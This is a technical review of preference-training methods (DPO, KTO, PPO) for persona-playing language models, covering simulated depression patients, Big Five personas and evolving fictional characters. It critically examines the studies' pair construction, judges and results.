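*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to simulate people with depression so that counsellors could practise on it. Training began with SFT on 3,209 human conversations from sources such as Reddit threads and transcripts of counselling videos. GPT-4o extracted a profile from each conversation, covering the client's circumstances, resistance to help, symptoms (each rated for severity) and distorted ways of thinking, such as expecting catastrophe. Six experts, each checking a few conversations, accepted 85% of the labels.

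The team decided against building preference pairs by sampling two replies from the fine-tuned model with the same profile and having GPT-4o pick the better one. In an earlier check of more than 4,000 replies by GPT-4o, the average reply fitted 96.0% of the attributes in its profile, and 31.7% of replies fitted all of them. With a profile of 25 attributes, the average reply would miss only one. Two replies to the same prompt would therefore usually be about equally good, and in at least a tenth of the pairs neither would have any fault (0.317² ≈ 0.10). GPT-4o also might not reliably detect a difference of one attribute, since the experts had rejected 15% of the traits it extracted.

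To get a stronger contrast, the team changed 30% of the attributes in the profile, for example from severe to mild, and had the model write the rejected reply from the altered version. The chosen reply came from the original profile. This is a milder form of the persona swap that Takayama and colleagues used. Suppose a client has severe insomnia and the counsellor asks about sleep. With the original profile, the model might say "Barely. I was up until four again." If the insomnia is changed to mild, it might say "Okay, mostly. I wake up early sometimes." But if only attributes unrelated to the question change, the two replies may not differ meaningfully.

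The same model writes both replies, so the pairs contain no difference between human and machine style. At the start of training, the chosen replies are samples from the policy itself, so their average gradient is roughly zero, as it was for the rejected replies in Pan and colleagues' theorem. The remaining gradient mostly pushes the model away from replies written for altered profiles. This can help the model separate mild symptoms from severe ones, but it can't teach the model anything new about how people with depression talk.

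### The probability-ratio filter

A reply written for an altered profile may be one that the model would almost never give with the original profile. Liu and colleagues remove such replies by comparing average token probabilities. For a reply $y$, they calculate

$$g(y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid C,P,y_{<t})\right),$$

with the original profile $P$ in the prompt for both replies. They keep a pair only if

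$$\frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)}<2.$$

If the chosen reply has an average token probability of 0.5, for instance, the rejected reply's must be above 0.25.

Averaging keeps a long reply from failing just for being long, but it also makes the rule more lenient towards long replies. Suppose one contradictory word in the rejected reply has a probability of 0.001, and every other token in both replies has a probability of 0.5. If the rejected reply has 20 tokens, the ratio is $500^{1/20}\approx1.36$ and the pair passes, but with five tokens the ratio rises to $500^{1/5}\approx3.47$ and the pair fails. The filter therefore tends to discard short, blunt contradictions, which may be the clearest examples of the wrong mood.

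Unlikely rejected replies may not be bad for training. In programming and mathematics, Cai and colleagues got better results with wrong answers that the reference model was less likely to write. Liu and colleagues report no results for thresholds other than 2, so the best rule for persona data is unclear.

A second rule keeps a pair only if GPT-4o gives the chosen reply a higher score for fitting its profile than the rejected reply. However, GPT-4o scores the chosen reply against the original profile and the rejected reply against the altered one. A rejected reply that portrays mild insomnia perfectly therefore gets full marks, so no chosen reply can beat it and the pair is discarded, even though it contains the intended contrast. It would make more sense to score both replies against the original profile.

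Of 4,778 pairs, 1,933 passed both rules. The team then trained for one pass with β = 0.1. The paper prints the loss on a pair as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)\big),$$

which isn't the DPO loss, because the push against the rejected reply gets stronger as that reply becomes less likely. The team used OpenRLHF, an established training library, so the formula is probably a misprint.

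### Ten experts and 250 pairs

For the second round of DPO, ten experienced counsellors and senior clinical psychology students chatted with the model from the first round. At each turn they saw two replies and judged which was closer to what a real depressed person with that profile would say. They made 317 comparisons. In 82.0% they preferred one reply, in 16.1% they called the two equally good, and in 1.9% equally bad. The team removed low-confidence labels and kept 250 pairs.

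| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference | Altered profile, checked by GPT-4o | Ten experts |
| Pairs or comparisons collected | 4,778 | 317 |
| Pairs kept | 1,933 | 250 |
| Reference model | SFT model | Model from the first round |
| Updates, at eight pairs each | About 240 | About 31 |

The experts usually saw a difference between two replies to the same profile, although the team had considered such pairs too weak for the first round. The experts may have noticed things that GPT-4o's checklist didn't cover, such as a phrase that sounded too polished. Some of their choices may have been arbitrary. Each expert labelled their own conversations, so it is unknown how often two experts would agree.

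We don't know what either round added, because Liu and colleagues tested only the finished model. They compared it with Patient-ψ and Roleplay-doh, two systems that prompt GPT-4o to play a patient. Fifteen counsellors and psychology students rated Eeyore higher on all five measures, including adherence to the profile, though some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The largest gains were in avoiding AI-like replies and in expressing emotion subtly. SFT on human conversations could explain both gains without DPO.

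An automatic interviewer barely distinguished the systems. For symptom severity, it gave Eeyore 4.29 out of 5, Patient-ψ 4.28 and Roleplay-doh 4.22. Liu and colleagues say they ran no ablations because experts are expensive and automatic tests are too insensitive. But they could have repeated GPT-4o's check after the first round to see whether the share of replies that fitted the whole profile had risen above 31.7%.

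Each round stopped after one pass because the model already ranked 100% of the pairs correctly. If this figure refers to the training pairs, it is weak evidence of how well the model would rank new ones. The model could also have reached perfect accuracy on such subtle judgements by relying on superficial cues.

### PsyAgent: damaging a good text

*PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026) defines a persona by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has one of six levels from 0 to 100. For every combination, Llama 3.3 70B wrote first-person texts about the character's background and how they behave in settings such as work, family and romance. Meng and Chen then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on these texts.

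For DPO, the chosen text is the one already used for SFT. A program makes the rejected text by damaging the chosen text in one of five ways, picked at random.

| Recipe | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Leaked scores | Adds an opening that states the character's Big Five scores, and turns the rest into bullet points |
| AI talk | Adds an opening in which the writer refers to itself as an AI system, and turns the rest into bullet points |
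| Wrong scene | Adds an opening about a different setting, such as family instead of work, and turns the rest into bullet points |
| Flipped persona | Adds an opening that reverses the character's extraversion, and swaps words such as "quiet" and "energetic" |
| Too short | Replaces the text with a summary, normally cut to 160 characters |

Only the flipped-persona recipe involves personality, and it changes just one of the five traits. The other four recipes produce about 80% of the pairs, and in those pairs a model can recognise the rejected text from its layout or opening words without using the personality profile. The SFT model was trained on first-person prose, so it probably seldom writes bullet points or states its scores. DPO can then lower the loss by making unlikely texts even less likely, with little effect on what the model writes.

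Meng and Chen's loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model, and it does not make the bullet points any harder to detect.

In the evaluation, a model writes a self-description from a target profile and then answers a 120-item personality questionnaire in character. Its score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentile points, between its measured traits and the target.

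| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.12 | 70.89 |
| SFT | 55.63 | 71.45 |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.21 | 72.37 |

DPO added 2.58 points for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger one, but the paper gives no margin of error for these gains. In another of its comparisons, a gain of 0.93 for the 3B model had a 95% interval from 0.09 to 1.82, so DPO's effect on that model could easily be close to zero.

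The scores are also less impressive than they look. The targets are spread evenly over the six levels, so a model that measured 50 on every trait, whatever its profile, would score about 70. After DPO, the 1B model is still well below that and the 3B model is barely above it. Training could have raised the scores partly by making the questionnaire results less extreme, without making the personalities more accurate.

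Human raters scored the full system's dialogues 4.91 out of 7 for persona consistency, compared with 4.07 without PsyAgent. These versions differed in the persona description as well as the training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO.

Meng and Chen also ran a length-matched control, which tests the prompt and not the DPO pairs. Removing the character's background from the prompt lowered the 3B model's score from 72.18 to 55.21. It also shortened the average prompt from 514 tokens to 286, which could itself have caused the drop. They therefore replaced the background with one of almost the same length from a character with a different personality. The score was 55.73, nearly as low as with no background, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the drop. However, the wrong background may mislead the model, as Meng and Chen point out, so the control doesn't isolate how much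 the right one helps.

A similar control would be useful for the DPO pairs, with the rejected text matching the chosen one in length, layout and style and differing only in the traits it expressed. If DPO still raised the score, the gain would be much better evidence that the model had learned about personality. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their rule-based pairs may not reflect what users prefer.

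### SimAI: reconstructing the profile

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents a patient as a causal network. The nodes are events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, and the links show which ones cause or reinforce others. For example, fear may lead to difficulty concentrating. The team used GPT-5 to expand 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 profiles.

SimAI has two models, both based on Qwen3 8B. The observer converts text into a network, and the actor plays the patient. The actor receives the complete network with some links marked as hidden, meaning the patient doesn't recognise or mention them at first. Each network has six versions, with between 1% and 16% of its links hidden.

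The preference pairs come from whole conversations:

1. For each version of a network, the actor has five conversations with a simulated therapist, using varied sampling settings.
2. The observer, now frozen, reads what the patient said in each conversation and reconstructs the network.
3. A program compares the reconstruction with the target network.
4. The conversations with the highest and lowest scores become the chosen and rejected ones, if the scores differ by enough.

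The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reconstructed links that are correct) with recall (the share of target links that the observer found). If the target has ten links and the observer reports eight, six of them correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60, and F1 is $2\times0.75\times0.60/(0.75+0.60)\approx0.67$. A link in the wrong direction counts as an error.

This produced about 6,900 pairs, which the team used for DPO with β = 0.1 and the SFT actor as the reference model. As in the approach that Eeyore's developers rejected, all the candidates share a prompt. SimAI gets more contrast by pairing the best and worst of five samples and by comparing whole conversations, in which small differences can add up. However, a single label then covers many replies, so if the patient reveals an important link only in the ninth reply, DPO still treats the first eight as part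 of the better conversation.

The table compares an untrained actor with the trained one, using the same networks. GPT-5 rated authenticity and realism from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Untrained actor | Trained actor |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning across repeated simulations | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Variety of behaviour across repeated simulations | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Alignment with the profile | 0.95 | 0.94 |
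| Authenticity | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Behavioural realism | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The trained actor went through both SFT on 423 simulated conversations and DPO. There is no result for SFT alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from DPO. The comparison also omits the reconstruction score, which the DPO stage was meant to raise.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees then interviewed SimAI, Eeyore, Patient-ψ and Roleplay-doh. SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and readiness for use in training (4.40). One evaluator praised its short, exhausted replies, such as "Numb" and "Not sure", when it played a severely depressed patient. But it scored only 3.87 for role consistency, compared with 4.47 for the best of the other systems. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour can look inconsistent. That may be so, but role consistency is the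 rating closest to persona consistency, and training a model to express its profile should have improved it.

In the automatic tests, Eeyore was highly repetitive when it had only a short profile. Preference training may have narrowed its range of responses, or the model may have needed detailed profiles like those it was trained on.

### What the observer can verify

The observer can test whether a conversation contains enough evidence to recover the links in the network. This is harder than looking for symptoms by name, because the direction of each link matters and wrong links lower the score. But it is easier than inferring a profile from scratch, because the observer receives a list of possible nodes and only has to connect them.

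The score doesn't measure anything outside the network. If a patient is 23 at the start of the conversation and 40 at the end, the score doesn't change. It also covers the conversation as a whole, so it doesn't penalise a patient for revealing a hidden link too early.

Reconstruction also can't show that the network was right. The observer built the target network from the written profile, so if the observer tends to infer a particular false link, that link may appear in both the target and the reconstruction and raise the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction measures consistency with the network and doesn't establish that the network explains how real people behave.

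Like APC's classifiers, the observer serves as a reward model. Its training included 1,400 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with GPT-5-mini judging whether the observer's proposed links were plausible. The actor could then learn through DPO alone, but the complete system still needed a trained scorer and reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues don't compare this with training the actor through PPO, as other researchers have done with simulated patients.

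### Experts, damage or reconstruction

The three sources of preference differ greatly in cost, and each gives the model a different way to do well without portraying the profile better.

| Source | Cost | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | At least 30 conversations with professionals for 250 pairs | Sounding like a typical depressed person, whatever the profile |
| Deliberate damage | Almost nothing once the good texts exist | Avoiding bullet points and odd openings |
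| Reconstruction | At least 34,500 simulated conversations for 6,900 pairs, plus the observer's training | Explaining the causes of one's own behaviour |

At the rate in the Eeyore study, experts would need to hold more than 800 conversations to produce as many preference pairs as SimAI. Experts can judge things that no current checklist covers, but in the study they judged realism and fit to the profile in a single question. They might prefer a short, gloomy reply because it seems realistic, even when the profile describes mild symptoms.

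Damaged texts have the most obvious shortcut, but it is also the easiest to remove, because a developer can read and rewrite the recipes. The shortcut in reconstruction is harder to avoid. The observer should add a link only if the text supports a causal connection, so it can find more links in "I get so anxious that I can't concentrate, and then I miss work" than in "I called in sick again." The second reply may be more realistic, especially for a patient who doesn't understand their own condition. The actor's instructions forbid it to mention the network, but the score doesn't penalise a patient who explains too much.

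Expert labels may be more valuable for testing a scorer than for training a model. In Eeyore, 250 labels were enough for only about 31 training updates. Before using an automatic scorer to rank thousands of conversations, a developer could use the same number of labels to estimate how often it agrees with experts, to within about six percentage points.

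## Fictional characters: changing with the story and keeping a voice

A simulated patient keeps one profile for the whole conversation, but a character in a story changes. In the television series *Friends*, Chandler Bing starts out joking about commitment and later becomes a devoted husband. *PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses him to illustrate "stale-state failure". A model that still mocks commitment in a scene from his marriage has his voice right but plays an earlier version of him. A model can also make the choices a character would make but in the wrong voice. Two 2026 studies measured what DPO adds after SFT, one for each problem.

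### The same question at different points in a novel

In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 19 novels. They used language models to process each novel and produce "arcs" for its main characters. An arc follows one aspect of a character, such as Harry Potter's sense of justice, through several phases, each with a range of chapters and a description. Harry moves from wanting wrongdoers punished in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth. For the test novels, people who had read the books checked the arcs and kept 205 of 223.

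The benchmark places a character in the same situation at every phase. In one example, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. The reference answer is refusal in an early phase, hesitation in the middle and acceptance later, so a model that always plays the same Harry gets some phases wrong. The situations include scenes from the novel, new events in its world and events in another era.

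An LLM judge gives each model four scores from 1 to 100:

- whether the character's action matches the reference
- whether the reasoning matches
- whether the reference reasoning would lead to that action
- whether the answers change in the right way from phase to phase

The overall score is the average across these measures and the three types of situation. When three annotators checked 70 of the judge's verdicts, a majority found the verdict plausible 87% of the time.

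Song and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and 32B on 12 other novels. For SFT, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the example answers after seeing the references. For DPO, they used 14,671 pairs in which the chosen reply was the reference answer for the right phase and the rejected reply was the answer for a neighbouring phase. This resembles the persona swap of Takayama and colleagues, but the wrong persona is an earlier or later version of the same character. The same pipeline wrote both replies, so the model can't tell them apart by human versus machine style. It also can't do well by always preferring forgiving answers, because a refusal would be right for the early Harry and wrong for the later one.

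The table shows the results on five test novels when the prompt includes the character's arc up to the current phase. The first three rows are averages of the published scores for each type of situation.

| Situation | 8B untrained | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 32B untrained | 32B SFT | 32B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene from the novel | 45.0 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 59.1 | 55.4 |
| New event in its world | 42.2 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 48.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
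| Another era | 42.1 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 49.1 | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| Overall | 43.1 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.4 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. DPO added 4.6 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one, which got worse on scenes from the novel. Song and colleagues suggest that a scene from the book often leaves a character little choice, so the right answers for neighbouring phases overlap. Their automatic check found that neighbouring answers were hard to tell apart in 68.5% of these scenes, compared with 22.8% of situations in another era. DPO may then train the model to prefer one right answer over another. But the smaller 8B model improved on the same scenes, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

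The larger model's gain also depended on the arc. With any of the five other kinds of context, it scored lower after DPO than after SFT (49.3 against 52.4 with chapter summaries, for example). The DPO model did worse with another character's arc in the prompt than with no arc. It seems to follow the description closely whether or not the description is right. A persona model should do this, but it means that errors in the persona do more harm.

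### Don Quixote and Hagrid

Song and colleagues also compared the 32B model's answers before and after DPO on 1,750 probes, each of which poses one situation across a character's phases. DPO improved the answers on 940 probes and made them worse on 702, with an average gain of 1.89 points on the 100-point scale. The DPO model scored 9.49 points higher than the untrained model on the same probes, so DPO accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. Each model answered only once per phase. In other comparisons involving this DPO model, the 95% intervals extend about 1.5 points either way, so the gain from DPO is probably real, but it is only slightly larger than that margin.

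Don Quixote is an example of DPO working as intended. After SFT, the model spoke like a knight in every phase ("Stand aside, good people, I go in service of order"). After DPO, it dropped the knightly voice in Quixote's repentant phase and asked his family to "come home, and let us settle what ought to be settled in peace". Song and colleagues explain that both replies in a preference pair are in character, so the contrast shows what changed between the phases. With SFT, the model must learn this from the right answer alone.

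Hagrid, the gamekeeper in the Harry Potter novels, came out worse. He talks in an expansive, sociable way, and his scenes usually involve several speakers. The DPO model compressed this into a first-person inner monologue and lost much of his idiom. In a closer reading of 180 probes, he was the only character for whom the first-person style did more harm than good. But that reading compared the DPO model with the untrained Qwen3 32B, which narrates scenes in the third person, so SFT could have caused the change before DPO began.

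None of the four scores measures how a character speaks, so a model could lose a character's voice and still score just as well. Someone noticed Hagrid's case only by looking at the text.

### Other ways to handle a changing character

Song and colleagues continued training the 32B DPO model with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using the first three scores as the reward. This raised the overall score on four of the test novels from 60.2 to 68.2, whereas DPO had added only 2.9 points. GRPO also recovered the loss on scenes from the novel, perhaps because, with a graded reward, the same answer can earn credit in two phases if it suits both. A different model supplied the reward, but it used the same scoring rules as the evaluation, which favours GRPO. The fourth score, for change across phases, which was not part of the reward, rose under the main judge but fell under two others.

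Tang and colleagues update the persona in the dialogue model's prompt instead of training the model. Their system changes a core trait such as personality only after evidence from at least 16 episodes, but a single important event can change a relationship. On long dialogues from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and Harry Potter, Qwen2.5 7B did better on all three of their measures with this method than with any of the existing prompt-based methods they tested. The method can be combined with DPO, which can teach a model to use the current persona description but doesn't keep it up to date.

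*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on what characters do as well as what they say. Each preference pair contrasts a character's real action in a novel with an invented one that fits the situation but not the character. The method adds an SFT term to the DPO loss to keep the real action likely. The model then has to pick the real action from four options.

| Model | Before training | After training |
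|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% | 78.0% |

The gains were nearly as large on books outside the training set. However, the wrong options in the test come from the same process as the rejected actions in training, so the models may have learned partly to recognise invented actions. One could check this by hiding the character's profile and history and measuring how far accuracy falls.

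### Rewriting a sentence in a character's voice

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) isolates voice from the rest of the conversation. The task is to rewrite a plain Chinese sentence as one of eight characters would say it, without changing its meaning. The prompt lists the character's typical words and punctuation, along with personality labels. The model, Qwen3 1.7B, writes a short plan, then the sentence.

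Zhu makes the rejected sentence by removing the list of words and punctuation and running the SFT model again. The result usually keeps the meaning but sounds bland. Zhu then puts the chosen sentence's plan in front of both sentences, so the plan cancels in the loss. Ji and colleagues' method has no such safeguard. When Zhu left the two plans different, the model ranked every pair correctly by step 60, but its main style score was no better than after SFT.

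An LLM judge rated persona consistency from 1 to 5, and five people rated some of the systems on the same scale.

| System | Persona (judge) | Naturalness (people) | Meaning kept (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with a plan | 2.79 | – | – |
| SFT with a plan, then DPO | 3.14 | 2.83 | 4.41 |
| Plain SFT | 3.80 | 2.60 | 4.47 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 4.92 | 3.02 | 3.24 |

DPO raised the persona score by 12.5%, but both baselines, plain SFT and GLM-4.7, did better. Plain SFT uses the same small model, data and word list, but not the plan, the numerical description of the character's sentence structure or DPO. GLM-4.7 is a much larger model that receives the word list, personality labels and two examples, but no further training.

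GLM-4.7's score is partly an artefact of the judge. Given a plain sentence about having no weekend plans except to keep training, GLM-4.7 had Zhongli, a video game character, studying alchemy to strengthen a contract with his homeland. In another case, it turned a question about an earthquake into an invitation to chat and added a cat noise, and the judge gave the result full marks. The C score has the same problem, but with persona facts instead of catchphrases. Still, people also rated GLM-4.7 the most natural, so its advantage isn't only due to the judge.

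### Is control at odds with natural expression?

Zhu attributes the gap with plain SFT to a trade-off: planning makes the style easier to control but the output sounds deliberate, while plain SFT imitates the character as a whole and seems more spontaneous.

Human raters, by contrast, preferred the DPO model to plain SFT, 2.83 to 2.60, when asked whether each sentence sounded like something the character would naturally say. In the Zhongli example, Zhu describes the plain SFT output as nearly verbatim, which hardly fits the idea of spontaneous imitation. Zhu also trained a version without the plan, and its automatic style score was lower, but the judge never rated its persona consistency, so the explanation for the persona consistency results is untested.

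The judge may be unreliable here. It rated plain SFT well below the DPO model for keeping the meaning (4.20 against 4.81), although people rated them about equally. Plain SFT was ahead on persona by 1.01 points before DPO and by 0.66 afterwards, so DPO closed about a third of the gap rather than creating it.

DPO slightly reduced similarity to the original sentence, from 0.897 after SFT to 0.878 on an automatic measure. Both sentences in a preference pair were supposed to keep the original meaning, so the pairs did little to train the model to preserve it.

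### What the pairs leave out

DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of answers that differ in their number of bold section headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then writes |
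|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO increased the number far beyond that in either example, until nearly every word was a heading. A persona model trained to prefer replies with two persona facts over replies with one could go wrong in the same way.

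The label on a preference pair doesn't always describe the difference the model learns from. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of mathematical solutions and found that accuracy improved slightly even when the chosen solution had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer. The model must have learned from something other than correctness.

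When a trait is equally common in the chosen and rejected replies, the optimum of the DPO loss leaves it as common as it was in the reference model. In the last row of the table, for example, the number of headings hardly changed. But the loss depends only on the margin between the two replies, so it does little to keep the trait equally common when training on a limited set of pairs. Hagrid's dialect could become less likely in both replies as a side effect of learning something else.

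*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured shifts of this kind inside models. Four runs that used a loss with no reference model ended with the model repeating itself. In those runs, the shared shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both chosen and rejected replies, but changed the margin by less than 3. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but the models kept writing normally even after three times the usual training. For a persona model trained with standard DPO, a gradual loss of voice is therefore a more realistic worry than a complete breakdown.

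The problem also appears in dialogue. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to act as therapists for autistic children without going along with a child's mistakes. The chosen and rejected replies differed only by small edits, but standard DPO still changed the probabilities of the words they shared, and larger changes were associated with more repetition. *TD-DPO* reduced these changes by giving less weight to the shared words in the rejected reply and more to the edited ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, this also raised the share of replies that an expert judged not to go along with the child's mistakes from 88% to 93%.

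Reweighting protects only wording that the two replies share. A developer could protect a character's voice by adding pairs in which both replies make the same decision but only one sounds like the character. For Hagrid, the rejected reply would be his own answer rewritten in standard English at the same length. An SFT term might also help, though one did not prevent the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments. Readers who know the book could then rate voice and behaviour separately to show whether one had improved while the other got worse.

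## What PPO costs and what it buys: the simulated-user experiment

Li and colleagues chose DPO for PAL as the simpler and more efficient method, but they did not run PPO. DPO saves a good deal of computing, and the amount is fairly easy to work out, but what a developer gives up in exchange is harder to determine. The most striking evidence on this comes from an experiment with simulated users, in which PPO beat KTO, a relative of DPO that also learns from a fixed set of labelled replies.

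### What DPO saves

PPO uses about four networks, while DPO uses two. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compare the work each method involves. Updating a network on a reply takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to process the reply and the equivalent of two to compute the gradients. The table applies this estimate to a single reply, assuming that all networks are the same size and that PPO uses each reply for one update.

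| Work on one reply, in forward passes | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the reply | – | – | 1 |
| Reference model | – | 1 | 1 |
| Reward model | – | – | 1 |
| Value model's predictions | – | – | 1 |
| Updating the policy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Updating the value model | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 10 |

A DPO pair contains two replies, so it costs 8 forward passes, or 6 if the developer has stored the reference values in advance.

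This count understates how long generation takes. A model writes a 200-token reply one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens at once. Besta and colleagues cite a report from the developers of OpenRLHF that generation and scoring take more than 90% of the running time. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a more even split for one PPO set-up. In a typical 582-second PPO step, generation took 181 seconds, the policy update 160 and the value model's update 151.

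Networks in training also use most of the memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every parameter. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. With 8-billion-parameter networks, that comes to 144 GB for DPO and 288 GB for PPO, not counting intermediate results. Memory-saving techniques can reduce both figures. *Efficient RLHF* proposes one for PPO, but leaves full PPO out of its experiments because of the "extreme cost".

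The value model accounts for much of the difference. In *Unlocking the Critic*, skipping the value model's updates made each step 28% shorter and freed 9.4 GB on each GPU. However, the value model first had to learn to predict rewards, which took 901 GPU-hours of ordinary PPO.

PPO also has more settings to tune. A developer has to choose how far one update can move the policy, how many updates to make on each batch of replies, how fast the value model learns and how to spread a reward over the tokens of a reply. DPO mainly needs β, a learning rate and a stopping point. A comparison with little tuning is therefore more likely to underrate PPO than DPO, which is one reason to be cautious about PPO's weaker result in the experiments by Takayama and colleagues.

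### What DPO still requires

Besta and colleagues describe DPO as "SFT-like, but not free". Developers still need an SFT stage and labelled pairs, but they can reuse the same pairs to try, say, five values of β, whereas PPO generates and scores new replies in every run. But the pairs don't change as the policy does, so they may not cover bad behaviour that it develops during training.

### A chat partner, a student and a patient

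In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the human in a conversation. Developers use simulated users to train and test other systems, such as tutors, and one that drifts out of character makes the results unreliable. For example, simulated patients with depression tend to recover after a few kind words from the therapist.

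The model played three roles:

- a chat partner with a long written biography
- a student with one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories
- a patient with one of 100 conditions, such as social anxiety or imposter syndrome

Another language model played the other side of the conversation. To create training data, the team had Llama 8B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B hold conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns, which produced about 39,000 lines for each role.

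The reward comes from an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B. For each line, the judge sees the persona $P$ and the line $y_t$, without the rest of the conversation, and decides whether they are consistent. If $J$ is 1 for a consistent line and 0 otherwise, the prompt consistency of a conversation with $T$ lines by the simulated user is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,y_t).$$

PPO doesn't require training a reward model here, because an existing model scores the replies using a prompt. That model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the policy. During training, the policy conducts whole conversations and gets a reward for each of its lines.

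Abdulhai and colleagues also scored each line for consistency with the speaker's earlier lines, but that score could rise in longer conversations while prompt consistency fell. Once a character has contradicted its persona, its later lines often agree with the mistake. In one conversation, a sustainability coordinator from Wisconsin claims to have grown up in the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue. He then describes a cliff rescue, which fits his new story but not his persona.

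The judge agreed with human raters on prompt consistency for 75% of the chat partner's lines, 90% of the student's and 88% of the patient's. The raters agreed with each other 71% to 75% of the time in these roles. The paper's text and tables give different values for agreement corrected for chance, but in both, the judge agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other.

### PPO against SFT and KTO

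Abdulhai and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on the generated conversations, then continued with either KTO or PPO. They did not run DPO. The table shows prompt consistency across about 40 new conversations for each method and role.

| Role | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
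| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO has the highest score in every role, but for the chat partner it added almost nothing because SFT had already reached 0.980. The paper's headline improvement of 58.5% for this role compares PPO with the untrained model, so it includes the gain from SFT. PPO improved on SFT by 0.168 for the student and 0.343 for the patient. The gain for the patient is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

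SFT may have done so well on the chat partner because Llama could learn from two models that played the role more consistently. Untrained Mistral scored 0.955 and untrained Gemma 0.871. But SFT trained on both consistent and inconsistent lines, and it made the patient worse. The experiment lacks the obvious baseline of SFT on only the lines that the judge had approved. This would need no reinforcement learning, and SFT took only half an hour.

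The new conversations used existing personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well PPO works for characters the model has never played.

### What KTO learns from

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), introduced in 2024, learns from single replies labelled good or bad. This is useful when a developer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no pairs. With $\delta$ for a reply's log-ratio, the loss in its basic form is

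$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(\delta-z)\big)\ \text{for a good reply},\qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-\delta)\big)\ \text{for a bad one}.$$

Here $z$ estimates the policy's divergence from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the replies the policy itself would give. KTO raises a good reply's log-ratio above this baseline and lowers a bad reply's below it. In DPO, the baseline is the other reply in the pair, which answers the same message for the same persona.

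This difference matters because the conversations came from three models of uneven quality. Untrained Gemma scored 0.511 as the student and Llama scored 0.824, so Gemma must have written a large share of the bad student lines. KTO can lower its loss on those lines partly by making Gemma's style less likely, whatever the persona. Pairs of replies from a single model would avoid the problem.

The labels were also crude. Abdulhai and colleagues averaged the consistency scores for each line and rounded the result to 0 or 1. A line that averaged 0.55 therefore counted as good, the same as a line that averaged 1, while a line that averaged 0.45 counted as bad.

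For the student and the patient, KTO scored well below the SFT model it started from. If the only problem were that KTO learns from old replies, it should have improved less than PPO, not declined sharply, so bad labels or unsuitable settings probably played a part. One possible source of bad labels is that the judge's YES means "contradicts the persona" in the chat partner's published transcripts but "consistent" in the patient's. Mixing up the two meanings when converting the answers into stored labels would train KTO in the wrong direction, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

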